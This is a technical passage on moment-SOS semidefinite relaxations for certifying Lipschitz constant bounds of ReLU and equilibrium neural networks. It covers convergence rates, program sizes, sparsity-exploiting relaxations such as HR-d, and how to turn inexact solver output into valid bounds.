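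Lipschitz constants also allow a simpler check. If the gradient norm at some input away from the kinks equals the upper bound, that bound is the true constant. For the dead-zone network, the slope at $x=2$ is 1, so the upper bound of 1 is exact. For the shifted-identity network, the flat-rank test could at best confirm that 2 is the optimum of the polynomial problem. The slope of that network is 1 at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the gradient check never succeeds for the bound of 2.

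### Equivalent descriptions relax differently

The two order-1 bounds for the dead-zone network come from constraints that are equivalent for slopes of 0 and 1. The same effect persists at higher orders. Henrion and Safey El Din (2026), in *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization*, study a problem that amounts to maximizing $x$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1. With the constraint $1-x^2\ge0$, order 1 is exact, since

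$$1-x=\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12(1-x^2).$$

The constraint $(1-x)^3(1+x)\ge0$ describes the same interval, but then the bound at order $d$ is exactly

$$1+\frac{1}{2d(d-1)}$$

for every $d\ge2$. It is 1.25 at order 2, about 1.083 at order 3 and still above 1 at every later order. The reason is the triple zero at the optimal point $x=1$. The polynomial $1-x$ has a simple zero there, while a sum of squares that vanishes at $x=1$ has at least a double one and any multiple of the constraint at least a triple one, so no certificate can match $1-x$ exactly.

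Splitting a constraint into simpler ones does not always help. Henrion and Safey El Din also minimize $x^3-x$ over $[-1,0]\cup[1,N]$. With the three constraints $x+1\ge0$, $x(x-1)\ge0$ and $N-x\ge0$, the order needed for an exact bound grows without limit as $N$ grows. With their product as the only constraint, order 3 is exact for every $N\ge2$.

### How fast the bounds converge

When no finite order is exact, the rate of convergence matters. The first general estimate, from 2007, guaranteed only that the error falls like a power of $1/\log d$. Later results improved this to a power of $1/d$, but the power depended on the constraints through the Łojasiewicz exponent $\ell\ge1$. The larger $\ell$ is, the farther a point can lie outside $K$ while violating the constraints only slightly.

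*Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (Gribling, de Klerk and Vera, May 2026) improved the rate for cubes from $1/d$ to $(\log d)^3/d^2$. *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, October 2026) largely settled the question with upper bounds on the error and examples that reach them. The proof assistant Lean has checked all the proofs in the October paper.

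| Constraints | Best earlier guarantee for the error | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Archimedean | $1/d^{1/(2\ell)}$ | $(\log d)^4/d^2$ |
| Archimedean, gradients of tight constraints linearly independent at every feasible point | $1/d^{1/2}$ | $1/d^4$ |
| Cube in its standard description | $(\log d)^3/d^2$ | $1/d^4$ |

The rates are optimal in the worst case, but many problems converge faster. The slowest example for the first row minimizes $x_3$ over the part of the unit ball where all coordinates are nonnegative. It uses the constraint $x_1x_2x_3+x_3^5\ge0$ in place of the equivalent $x_3\ge0$. If it used $x_3\ge0$, the bound would be exact immediately.

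For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the condition in the second row requires that, away from the boundary of the region, the neurons receiving exactly zero at any one input have linearly independent incoming weights. The ramp and dead-zone networks satisfy both this condition and general position, while the shifted-identity network satisfies neither. Networks in general position therefore also have the faster guarantee, unless the condition happens to fail at the boundary.

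These rates are nevertheless of little use for judging a particular Lipschitz bound. Their constants depend on the number of variables, the objective and the constraints, and the rates describe the error as $d$ grows without limit. For one hidden layer, the error is exactly zero from order $n+1$ on. In practice one needs the error at order 1 or 2, which the theory does not bound usefully.

Blomenhofer and colleagues also analyze certificates that can multiply different constraints together. For general bounded sets, this improves the worst-case error only from $(\log d)^4/d^2$ to $(\log d)^2/d^2$. Henrion and Safey El Din point out that $m$ constraints then need $2^m$ semidefinite matrices instead of $m+1$.

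### The size of the programs

With $n$ variables, the moment matrix has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows, one for each monomial of degree at most $d$, and there are $\binom{n+2d}{2d}$ moments. For fixed $d$, these numbers grow like $n^d$ and $n^{2d}$.

| Variables | Order | Rows of the moment matrix | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | about 1.7 billion |
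| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 501,501 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 501,501 | about 42 billion |
| 1,000 | 3 | 167,668,501 | about $1.4\times10^{15}$ |

Storing one matrix with 501,501 rows takes about 2 terabytes. The number of moments is a tighter limit, because standard interior-point methods solve, at every step, a linear system with one unknown per moment. For 100 variables at order 2, the coefficients of this system alone would fill about 170 terabytes. With 20 variables, there are 10,626 moments and the coefficients take less than a gigabyte.

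The exact ReLU problem for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons has 2,068 variables, so its moment matrix has 2,069 rows at order 1 and 2,141,415 at order 2. Chen and colleagues note that current solvers cannot handle the full second-order relaxation even when $n$ is not very large.

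## Keeping the relaxations small

Order 2 is exact for the dead-zone network, but for a real network the order-2 program is far too large to set up. For the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the exact problem has 2,068 variables. The methods below also treat the inputs to the 500 neurons as variables, for a total of 2,568. The order-2 moment matrix then has 3,301,165 rows, would take about 87 terabytes to store, and would contain 1.8 trillion different moments.

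Smaller relaxations impose only some of the moment conditions. The bound is valid whichever conditions one drops, because the moments of every actual distribution satisfy all of them, but its tightness depends on which conditions remain.

### One moment matrix per clique

LiPopt shrinks its linear programs by using only products of variables from the same clique. In 2006, Hayato Waki and co-authors, and separately Lasserre, applied the same restriction to the moment hierarchy. Each clique gets its own moment matrix, and each constraint's localizing matrix uses only the variables of one clique that contains all the variables in the constraint. If two cliques share variables, the moments of those variables must be equal in both matrices.

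Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimizing $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ subject to $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$ and $x_2^2+x_3^2\le1$. The cliques are $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$. At order 1, two moment matrices with three rows each replace one with four rows. The two share the entries $E[x_2]$ and $E[x_2^2]$, and $E[x_1x_3]$ no longer appears.

The reduction in matrix size grows with the number of variables. If each of 1,000 variables interacts only with its neighbors in a chain, the order-2 relaxation needs 999 moment matrices with 6 rows each instead of one with 501,501 rows.

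On the dual side, the certificate splits into one part per clique:

$$\lambda-p=\sum_k\Big(\sigma_{0,k}+\sum_{i}\sigma_{i,k}\,g_i\Big),$$

where the sums of squares $\sigma_{0,k}$ and $\sigma_{i,k}$ use only variables of clique $k$. This is a special kind of Putinar certificate, so the sparse bound is never better than the dense bound of the same order. It still converges to the optimum if the cliques have the running intersection property and the constraints of each clique satisfy the Archimedean condition on their own, as *Global Extendability of Local Atoms in Sparse Moment Relaxations* (2026) recalls. The flat-rank test needs more care here, because optimal points found clique by clique may not fit together. Lasserre's 2006 condition therefore also requires the moment matrices on the overlaps between cliques to have rank 1.

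At order 1, the sparse and dense bounds of a quadratic problem are equal if the cliques have the running intersection property, because one can then always fill in the missing entries, such as $E[x_1x_3]$, so that the full matrix is positive semidefinite.

Splitting the matrix can be slower, however. In *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization*, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) tested a problem with 100 variables and 13 cliques of 37 to 88 variables. The sparse and dense order-1 programs gave the same bound, but the sparse one took 139 seconds and the dense one took 10. The sparse program was slower because it had to keep many large, overlapping matrices consistent.

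### Why the layer equations spoil the cliques

In the exact ReLU problem, the slope constraint of neuron $j$ is $(u_j-\tfrac12)(a_j^\top x+b_j)\ge0$, where $a_j$ contains the neuron's incoming weights. In a fully connected network, this constraint involves all 784 inputs as well as $u_j$, so the smallest clique that contains it has 785 variables. The order-2 moment matrix of that clique has 309,291 rows, and the relaxation needs 500 such matrices for this network.

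The objective makes the cliques even larger, because it multiplies every step variable by every slope. The standard clique construction then gives one clique of 1,284 variables, containing all inputs and all slopes, and 784 cliques that each contain all slopes and one step variable.

Giving each neuron's input its own variable, $z_j=a_j^\top x+b_j$, reduces the slope constraint to $(u_j-\tfrac12)z_j\ge0$, which has only two variables. The constraints on the network's input and on the step involve one variable each. The objective and the 500 layer equations, each of which ties one $z_j$ to all inputs, still involve many variables. Chen and colleagues call such a problem nearly sparse, because a few constraints don't fit the pattern of the others.

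### The heuristic relaxation HR-d

HR-$d$ uses order $d$ for the constraints that fit into small cliques and the lowest possible order for the layer equations. With one hidden layer, the cliques are the pairs $\{x_k,t_k\}$, one per input coordinate, and $\{u_j,z_j\}$, one per neuron. For a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\bar x$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & E\big[t^\top A^\top \mathrm{diag}(u)\,c\big]\\
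\text{subject to}\quad & E[1]=1,\qquad M_1\succeq0,\\
& E\big[z_j-a_j^\top x-b_j\big]=0,\qquad E\big[(z_j-a_j^\top x-b_j)^2\big]=0,\\
& M_d(x_k,t_k)\succeq0,\quad M_{d-1}(1-t_k^2)\succeq0,\quad M_{d-1}\big(\varepsilon^2-(x_k-\bar x_k)^2\big)\succeq0,\\
& M_d(u_j,z_j)\succeq0,\quad M_{d-1}(u_j^2-u_j)=0,\quad M_{d-1}\big((u_j-\tfrac12)z_j\big)\succeq0.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $M_1$ is the dense order-1 moment matrix of all the variables, $M_d(x_k,t_k)$ is the order-$d$ moment matrix of only $x_k$ and $t_k$, and each localizing matrix uses only the variables of its own clique.

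The dense matrix $M_1$ is necessary because the objective contains products such as $t_ku_j$ and the squared layer equations contain products such as $x_1x_2$. No clique contains these pairs of variables, so without $M_1$ nothing would restrict their moments.

One squared layer equation per neuron is enough to make $z_j$ interchangeable with $a_j^\top x+b_j$ in every moment of degree 2. Let $q=z_j-a_j^\top x-b_j$, and let $r$ be any polynomial of degree at most 1. Since $M_1$ is positive semidefinite, $E[(sq+r)^2]\ge0$ for every number $s$. The squared layer equation gives $E[q^2]=0$, so $2sE[qr]+E[r^2]\ge0$ for all $s$, which is possible only if $E[qr]=0$.

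For the MNIST network, the program at order 2 has these parts:

| Part | Number | Rows of each |
|---|---|---|
| Dense order-1 moment matrix | 1 | 2,569 |
| Moment matrices of the cliques | 1,284 | 6 |
| Localizing matrices of the inequalities | 2,068 | 3 |
| Layer equations | 1,000 | – |

The dense matrix still contains 3.3 million different moments. That many would be prohibitive at order 2, but at order 1 each moment has its own entry in the matrix. A solver can therefore treat the matrix as the unknown, with only some tens of thousands of equations, one per linear condition. Chen and colleagues solved the program for this network on a laptop in a few hours.

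### What HR-d guarantees

The HR-$d$ bound is always valid, since every input, step and matching choice of slopes satisfies all the conditions. HR-1 is Shor's relaxation, because the layer equations make the versions with and without $z$ equivalent at degree 2. Raising $d$ only adds conditions, so HR-$d$ is never worse than Shor's relaxation.

Chen and colleagues sketch an argument that, as $d$ grows, the solutions approach the moments of a distribution that satisfies the layer equations exactly. That conclusion would follow if all the matrices came from one common distribution, but HR-$d$ does not enforce this. It only requires the small matrices to agree with the dense one on moments of degree 1 and 2.

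The dead-zone network shows that the gap can be permanent. On the interval from $-2$ to 2, take again the two-point distribution that reached 1.6 at order 1, with $t=1$, $u_1=0.8+0.2x$ and $u_2=0.8-0.2x$. Its moments satisfy every condition on $M_1$. For the clique $\{u_1,z_1\}$, with $z_1=x-1$, the averages are

$$E[u_1]=E[u_1^2]=0.8,\qquad E[z_1]=-1,\qquad E[z_1^2]=5,\qquad E[u_1z_1]=0.$$

Another distribution with the same averages has $u_1=1$ and $z_1=0$ with probability 0.8, and $u_1=0$ and $z_1=-5$ with probability 0.2. Both points satisfy the slope constraints, so the distribution's moments satisfy the clique's conditions at every order. By symmetry, the same holds for the second neuron. HR-$d$ therefore cannot give a bound below 1.6 for any $d$, although the true constant is 1.

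The value $z_1=-5$ would require the input $x=-4$, which lies outside the interval. Interval arithmetic gives the constraint $-3\le z_1\le1$ and a corresponding one for $z_2$. Adding both rules out this value and lowers the bound to $\tfrac43$, again at every order from 2 on.

To reach 1, the relaxation must include the two neurons in one clique. In the merged clique $\{u_1,z_1,u_2,z_2\}$, the order-2 relaxation can multiply both slope constraints by $(u_1+u_2-1)^2$, as the dense order-2 certificate does. The layer equations give the missing relation $z_1+z_2=-2$ through $M_1$. The merged clique's order-2 moment matrix has 15 rows.

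| Relaxation of the dead-zone problem | Inputs from $-2$ to 2 | Inputs from $-10$ to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HR-1 (Shor) | 1.894 | 1.995 |
| HR-2 | 1.600 | 1.980 |
| HR-2 with bounds on $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1.333 | 1.818 |
| HR-2 with one clique for both neurons | 1 | 1 |

HR-2 thus tightens the description of each neuron separately, but adds no order-2 condition on whether two neurons can be on at the same time.

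### Deeper networks

Each further hidden layer multiplies every term of the objective by another slope. With two hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons, the objective is a sum of cubic terms $t_i\,u_{1j}\,u_{2k}$, whose moments are not in $M_1$. An order-2 moment matrix for the clique $\{t_i,u_{1j},u_{2k}\}$ would contain them, but each such matrix has 10 rows, and the relaxation would need one for every path through the network.

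Introducing a new variable for each product $u_{1j}u_{2k}$ makes the objective quadratic but adds $n_1n_2$ variables and as many equations. With 100 neurons in each layer, this adds 10,000 variables to the dense matrix. Chen and colleagues reject this approach because no semidefinite solver handles matrices of that size.

In their own experiments they keep the variables as they are and add only the part of the order-2 matrix that contains the cubic moment:

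$$\begin{pmatrix}1&E[t]&E[uv]\\E[t]&E[t^2]&E[tuv]\\E[uv]&E[tuv]&E[u^2v^2]\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

where $t$, $u$ and $v$ stand for one step variable and one slope from each layer. Because slopes are 0 or 1, $E[u^2v^2]$ must equal $E[uv]$. The program needs this equation, since otherwise $E[u^2v^2]$ could grow without limit and the cubic moment with it. With $n_0$ inputs, there are $n_0n_1n_2$ such matrices. Alternatively, one larger matrix for each neuron of the second hidden layer can hold the cubic moments for all $t_i$ and $u_{1j}$ at once.

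The degree also stays at 2 if one computes the gradient layer by layer, as backpropagation does. For two hidden layers, let

$$y_2=\mathrm{diag}(u_2)\,c,\qquad r=A_2^\top y_2,\qquad y_1=\mathrm{diag}(u_1)\,r.$$

The objective is then $t^\top A_1^\top y_1$, which is quadratic. Since $y_2$ and $r$ are linear in $u_2$, only the $n_1$ entries of $y_1$ are new variables. With $m$ hidden layers, there is one new variable for each neuron in the first $m-1$ hidden layers.

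These variables also need bounds. For a slope $u$ between 0 and 1, $y=ur$ implies $y^2\le yr$. Adding this inequality keeps $E[y^2]$ bounded at order 1.

For 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the costs compare as follows.

| Treatment of the cubic terms | New variables | New moments beyond $M_1$ | Extra matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable for each product of slopes | 10,000 | none | none, but $M_1$ gains 10,000 rows |
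| Small matrices | none | 7.85 million | 7.84 million with 3 rows |
| One matrix per neuron of the second layer | none | 8.84 million | 100 with 885 rows |
| Backpropagated values | 100 | none | none, and $M_1$ gains 100 rows |

Backpropagated values take by far the least computation, but they contain less information. With a variable for each product, the relaxation can constrain every pair of neurons separately, whereas each entry of $y_1$ combines the contributions of the whole second layer into one number.

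### Equilibrium networks

The hidden vector $z$ of an equilibrium network, whose hidden layer feeds its output back into itself, solves the equation

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz+Ux+b),$$

and the network's output is $Cz$ plus a constant. In a monotone equilibrium network, the matrix $W$ satisfies $v^\top(I-W)v\ge m\|v\|^2$ for all $v$ and some $m>0$, which guarantees exactly one solution $z$ for every input.

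The gradient of such a network cannot be written as a fixed product of weights and slopes. Let $s$ contain the slopes of the hidden neurons, and let $v$ contain weights that combine the outputs into a single number. Differentiating the equation for $z$ gives

$$r=C^\top v+W^\top y,\qquad y=\mathrm{diag}(s)\,r,$$

and the gradient is $U^\top y$. The vector $y$ depends on $r$, which in turn depends on $y$. Substituting one equation into the other repeatedly would produce terms of every degree, as in a network with infinitely many layers. With $y$ and $r$ as variables, however, both equations and the objective $t^\top U^\top y$ are quadratic. Chen and colleagues used this in their 2021 paper on these networks and solved only the order-1 relaxation.

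With $n_0$ inputs, $p$ hidden neurons and $K$ outputs, the problem has $2n_0+4p+2K$ variables, or 1,936 for an MNIST network with 87 hidden neurons. Bounds and redundant constraints were added to avoid numerical trouble, and the program took about half an hour to solve.

They compared the result with an earlier bound that needs no optimization. It is the largest singular value of $U$ divided by $m$, times the norm of $C$. In the Euclidean norm, the semidefinite program lowered the bound only from 4.80 to 4.67. In the largest-coordinate norm, it lowered it from about 824 to about 109. The earlier bound is Euclidean, and converting it to the largest-coordinate norm multiplies it by $\sqrt{784}=28$. The large improvement therefore comes mostly from working in the largest-coordinate norm from the start.

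Of the first 100 MNIST test images, even the smaller constant certified only 24 against changes of 0.01 per pixel and none against 0.05. A semidefinite program that bounds the differences between class scores directly, without a Lipschitz constant, certified 99 at 0.01 and 24 at 0.05. However, that program must be solved again for every image and every competing class, which takes up to 1,350 seconds per image, while a single Lipschitz bound works for all images.

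The input dimension soon becomes the obstacle. According to Chen and colleagues, the solver Mosek can handle only matrices with fewer than 5,000 rows. Both this program and HR-$d$ put an input variable and a step variable for every input value in one matrix. A colour image with 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the matrix would have more than 6,144 rows even without counting the neurons.

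### Between order 1 and order 2

The merged clique in the dead-zone example is a special case of the sublevel hierarchy, a general method that the same group published in 2021. It starts from the order-1 relaxation and adds order-2 matrices for selected small subsets of the variables. The level is the size of the subsets, and the depth is the number of subsets for each constraint. Level 0 is Shor's relaxation, and at the highest level a single subset contains all variables, which gives the full order-2 relaxation. HR-2 corresponds to level 2 for the constraints on single neurons and inputs, and level 0 for the layer equations.

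An added matrix has 15 rows at level 4, 28 at level 6 and 45 at level 8, regardless of the number of variables in the problem, so the user can raise the level until memory runs out. Between levels 0 and 8, the improvement in the bound depends strongly on the problem. Max-cut is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups to maximize the total weight of the edges between them. On a sparse weighted graph with 800 nodes and a best known cut of 564, level 6 lowered the upper bound from 629.2 to 564.6. On a nearly complete weighted graph with 80 nodes and a best cut of 227, level 8 only lowered it from 270.0 to 258.8.

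Chen and colleagues also applied the sublevel hierarchy to Lipschitz constants of networks with one hidden layer and report better bounds than Shor's. The choice of subsets is a weak point for fully connected networks. The 500 neurons of the MNIST network form 124,750 pairs, and an order-2 matrix for every pair would require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues choose subsets of variables with neighbouring indices, but the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and gives no information about which neurons exclude each other.

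There appears to be no known algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best subsets. In a comparison of eight selection rules on max-cut problems, choosing the subsets at random gave the best bound in four of eight settings. For ReLU networks, the dead-zone example suggests choosing neurons that cannot be on together but would make the gradient steep if they were.

### Term sparsity

Unlike the clique construction, which groups variables, term sparsity groups monomials. The method builds a graph with one node for each monomial that indexes a row of the moment matrix. It connects two monomials if their product occurs in the problem or is a square, such as $x_1^2x_2^2$. It then adds edges as in the clique construction and keeps one small matrix for each fully connected group.

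The polynomial $x_1^4+x_2^4-x_1x_2$ shows the effect. Its order-2 moment matrix has six rows, for the monomials $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. The graph splits them into the groups $\{1,x_1^2,x_2^2\}$, $\{1,x_1x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$. These smaller matrices are enough to prove the exact minimum $-\tfrac18$, since

$$x_1^4+x_2^4-x_1x_2+\tfrac18=\left(x_1^2-x_2^2\right)^2+2\left(x_1x_2-\tfrac14\right)^2,$$

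and each square uses monomials from a single group. Cliques of variables would save nothing here, because both variables occur together in a term.

Magron and Wang describe combining both kinds of sparsity to handle power-grid problems with tens of thousands of variables and constraints. They also apply term sparsity to problems such as max-cut and the stability of control systems. Their chapter on neural networks uses only cliques and HR-$d$.

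Term sparsity is unlikely to help much with a fully connected network. For the MNIST network, the objective alone has 392,000 terms, one for each weight, and the slope constraints contain as many products of a slope and an input. Pruned or convolutional networks have far fewer terms. The small matrices for cubic moments apply the same idea by hand, keeping only the monomials $1$, $t$ and $uv$.

### Chains of intermediate values

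A polynomial with many terms can still be easy to evaluate step by step. Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda (2026), in *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization*, consider polynomials that one can compute as a chain

$$s_1=F_1(x_1),\qquad s_i=F_i(s_{i-1},x_i),\qquad p(x)=s_n,$$

where each state $s_i$ is a short list of numbers. If every step is linear in the previous state, the chain is called a tensor train. For example, $s_i=s_{i-1}^2+x_i$ soon produces a polynomial in which all variables occur together, although each state is a single number.

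Treating the states as variables creates the missing sparsity. The cliques are $\{s_{i-1},x_i,s_i\}$, so their size depends on the length of the states, not on the number of variables. A second version groups only $s_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ and replaces $s_i$ by $F_i(s_{i-1},x_i)$ in the conditions that link one step to the next. Its matrices are smaller at the same order, but it may need a higher order because the substitution raises the degree. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues prove that both versions converge.

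Their neural-network example bounds the range of values that a small network can reach, not its Lipschitz constant. The network has cubic activations, three hidden values and 20 stages with one input each.

The Lipschitz problem fits the chain form. For one hidden layer with $n$ neurons, the input $x$ and step $t$ enter only through the sums $a_j^\top x$ and $a_j^\top t$. The chain builds up these sums one input coordinate at a time, so its state contains $2n$ numbers however many inputs the network has.

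This helps only if the number of neurons $n$ is small. With 5 neurons, each clique has 22 variables and an order-2 matrix with 276 rows, but one could just as well check the 32 activation patterns one by one. With 20 neurons, the matrix has 3,486 rows, and an MNIST network would need 784 such matrices.

Long chains can also make the solver inaccurate. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues minimized polynomials with up to 1,000 variables, which they had constructed to have a minimum of 2. With 1,000 variables, the version with smaller matrices took 30 seconds and returned 2.045, while the other took 36 minutes and returned 2.076. Both results should have been lower bounds on the minimum, but rounding errors had pushed them above it.

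## When a solver's answer is a valid bound

The guarantees for relaxations apply to their exact optimal values. Solvers use rounded numbers and stop once the constraints hold approximately, so the value they report can be on the wrong side of the quantity it is meant to bound, as in the test with 1,000 variables above.

Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, found the same error when minimizing $(1-x_1^2)(1-x_2^2)$ over the square $[-1,1]^2$. The minimum is 0, and the exact value of the relaxation is slightly negative at every order. At order 30, the solver CSDP returned a sum-of-squares value of $+1.8\times10^{-7}$, which is above the minimum and therefore not a lower bound.

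Wrong values can also look convincing. In another of Kočvara's problems, the exact value at order $d$ is $-1/(d(d-2))$. From about order 9, the values from CSDP and the commercial solver MOSEK shrank smoothly but much too slowly. At order 11 they were about $-0.015$ instead of $-0.0101$, and some of the solvers Kočvara tried reported a wrong value of this kind as optimal. A solver with about four times the usual precision reproduced the formula. In Kočvara's three problems, the errors became serious between orders 5 and 9. Lipschitz bounds use orders 1 and 2, where trouble comes mainly from the size of the programs and the form of the constraints.

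### The side that proves a bound

For a maximization problem, every feasible moment solution and every feasible certificate of order $d$ satisfy

$$E[p]\le\rho_d\le\lambda.$$

Only the right-hand inequality helps with certification. A feasible certificate proves that $p\le\lambda$ even if the solver stopped far from the optimum, because stopping early only makes $\lambda$ larger. A feasible moment solution can have any value below $\rho_d$, including values below the true Lipschitz constant. For the dead-zone network, the moments of the single point $x=0$, $u_1=u_2=0$ satisfy every constraint and give the value 0, although the constant is 1.

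Likewise, feasible weights in LiPopt's linear programs prove a bound even if they are not optimal.

### Adding the residual to the bound

In practice the certificate's equations hold only approximately. Collecting all the mismatches in a polynomial $e$, called the residual, gives the exact identity

$$\lambda-p=\sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_i g_i+e.$$

By the same argument as for an exact certificate, $p\le\lambda-e$ on the feasible set. If $e\ge-\delta$ there, then $\lambda+\delta$ is a valid bound. A simple choice of $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of $e$, each multiplied by the largest absolute value its monomial takes on the feasible set.

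Take the dead-zone network on the interval from $-2$ to 2, with two inequalities per slope. The exact order-1 bound is 1.6. Suppose that a solver stops early and reports $\lambda=1.5928$ with the certificate

$$\begin{aligned}&\tfrac12(u_1+u_2-1.598)^2+\tfrac12(u_1-u_2-0.4x)^2\\&+0.4\big[u_1(x-1)+u_2(-x-1)\big]+0.079\,(4-x^2)\\&+(u_1-u_1^2)+(u_2-u_2^2).\end{aligned}$$

Multiplied out, this is $1.592802-0.998(u_1+u_2)+0.001x^2$. It should equal $1.5928-u_1-u_2$, so the residual is

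$$e=-0.000002-0.002(u_1+u_2)-0.001x^2.$$

The slopes are at most 1 and $x^2$ is at most 4, so $e\ge-0.008002$ and the corrected bound is $1.5928+0.008002=1.600802$. No order-1 certificate can prove a bound as small as the reported value of 1.5928.

This calculation assumes that the sums of squares are exact, but a solver's Gram matrix $G$ may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. One can compute an approximate factorization $G\approx LL^\top$, replace $G$ with $LL^\top$, which is always positive semidefinite, and include the difference in the residual $e$. The residual must be computed in exact arithmetic or with guaranteed rounding bounds.

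LiPopt's linear programs are easier to correct. One sets any negative weights to zero and recomputes the residual. All variables lie between 0 and 1, so no monomial exceeds 1 and $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute values of the residual's coefficients. Small errors can still add up. An MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons has 392,055 equations at degree 2, and an error of $10^{-6}$ in each would raise the bound by up to 0.39.

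Some solvers work mainly on the moment side, but they usually also return multipliers for the constraints. Write the program as maximizing $\langle C,M\rangle$ subject to $\langle A_i,M\rangle=b_i$ and $M\succeq0$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds the products. For any multipliers $y_i$, let $S=\sum_i y_iA_i-C$. Then

$$\langle C,M\rangle=\sum_i b_iy_i-\langle S,M\rangle.$$

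If $S$ is positive semidefinite, $\sum_i b_iy_i$ is an upper bound. If its smallest eigenvalue is $-\mu$ and the diagonal entries of $M$ add up to at most $T$, then $\sum_i b_iy_i+\mu T$ is an upper bound. For the order-1 matrix with 2,569 rows from the MNIST example, with all variables scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, $T$ is at most 2,569, so a smallest eigenvalue of $-10^{-6}$ raises the bound by at most 0.0026.

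### Exact rational certificates

Sometimes one wants an exact identity that a computer algebra system or a proof assistant can check. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) summarizes the usual method, which comes from Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo. The method rounds the entries of the numerical Gram matrix to rational numbers, then projects the result onto the matrices that reproduce the polynomial exactly. The projection needs only rational arithmetic, but it can destroy positive semidefiniteness unless all eigenvalues of the numerical matrix are far enough above zero.

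At the optimal bound, the Gram matrix has no margin for rounding. If $x^*$ is an optimal point, $\lambda-p$ is zero there, so $\sigma_0(x^*)=0$ and the Gram matrix is singular. A slightly looser bound can restore the margin. *Sum-of-Squares proofs of logarithmic Sobolev inequalities on finite Markov chains* (2021) solves a slightly stronger program first, which leaves a margin for rounding. For a Lipschitz bound, one can set $\lambda$ to 0.1% above the solver's value and look for any certificate with positive definite Gram matrices, provided the constraints allow one.

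Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, need no margin in the numerical matrix. They add a small multiple of an identity that writes the number 1 as a certificate. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, for example,

$$1=\tfrac12(1+x^2)+\tfrac12(1-x^2).$$

One of their examples certifies that $x\ge-1$ on this interval. The exact certificate is $x+1=\tfrac12(1+x)^2+\tfrac12(1-x^2)$. If rounding changes the weight of $1-x^2$ from 0.5 to 0.4999, the remaining polynomial is $0.5001+x+0.4999x^2$, which is slightly negative near $x=-1$ and so is not a sum of squares. Adding $2\times10^{-8}$ times the identity for 1 repairs the certificate, which then proves $x\ge-1-2\times10^{-8}$.

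With the region scaled to unit size, the worst-case repair given by Henrion and colleagues is the size of the mismatch multiplied by $d+1$ for a ball, where $d$ is the order, or by the number of rows of the moment matrix for a box. For the 2,569-row matrix at order 1, the factor is 2 for a ball and 2,569 for a box. The ball is not always better, because a ball that contains a high-dimensional box has a large radius, and scaling it to unit size enlarges the mismatch.

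### Large regions and squared equations

Corrections of this kind need a bounded region. The residual term $-0.001x^2$ in the dead-zone example requires a correction of 0.004 when $x$ lies between $-2$ and 2, and 0.1 when it lies between $-10$ and 10. On the whole real line, no constant can compensate for it.

An unbounded region also makes the relaxation harder to solve. On the whole line, the order-1 relaxation of the dead-zone problem with one inequality per slope takes values arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it. To come within $10^{-6}$ of 2, a solver has to increase $E[x^2]$ to about 500,000, while the moments of the slopes stay near 1. Chen and colleagues' ball of radius 10 avoids this kind of difficulty. A ball constraint on all variables also guarantees that the moment and certificate programs have the same optimal value at every order, as Stilck França and Mai (2025) recall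 in *Quantum speed-ups for solving semidefinite relaxations of polynomial optimization*.

Squared equations cause a different problem. For each layer equation $q=0$, where $q=z_j-a_j^\top x-b_j$, HR-$d$ imposes $E[q^2]=0$. If $c$ is the vector of coefficients of $q$, this means $c^\top M_1c=0$, so every feasible moment matrix is singular. Interior-point methods, however, approach the solution through positive definite matrices. The usual theorem that the primal and dual have equal optimal values also requires a positive definite feasible matrix, so it doesn't apply here.

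The effect on certificates shows up when one maximizes $q$ subject to $q^2=0$. The maximum is 0, and for every $\tau>0$

$$\frac1{4\tau}-q=\tau\Big(q-\frac1{2\tau}\Big)^2-\tau q^2$$

proves the bound $1/(4\tau)$. A bound of $10^{-6}$ therefore needs $\tau=250{,}000$, and no finite $\tau$ gives 0. On the moment side, a solver that accepts $E[q^2]=10^{-8}$ allows $q=10^{-4}$. HR-$d$ also requires $E[q]=0$, but products such as $E[qu_j]$ can still be wrong by about $10^{-4}$.

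Replacing $z_j$ by $a_j^\top x+b_j$ in $M_1$ avoids this. The layer equations then hold exactly, and the matrix for the MNIST network shrinks from 2,569 rows to 2,069. The small matrices for the pairs $\{u_j,z_j\}$ have a similar defect at order 2, because $u_j^2=u_j$ makes two of their six rows equal. Deleting one of these two rows and the matching column removes the defect without changing the bound.

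### What limits interior-point methods

For a semidefinite program with one matrix of $N$ rows and $M$ equations, Stilck França and Mai give the running time of an interior-point method as

$$O\big(\sqrt N\,(MN^2+M^\omega+N^\omega)\log(1/\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy and $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is 3 for the standard algorithm. High accuracy is cheap, since each further digit adds only a fixed amount of work. The expensive part is still the linear system at every step, which here has one unknown per equation. With 30,000 equations, its coefficients take 7.2 gigabytes. Doubling the number of equations quadruples the memory and multiplies the time for solving the system by eight.

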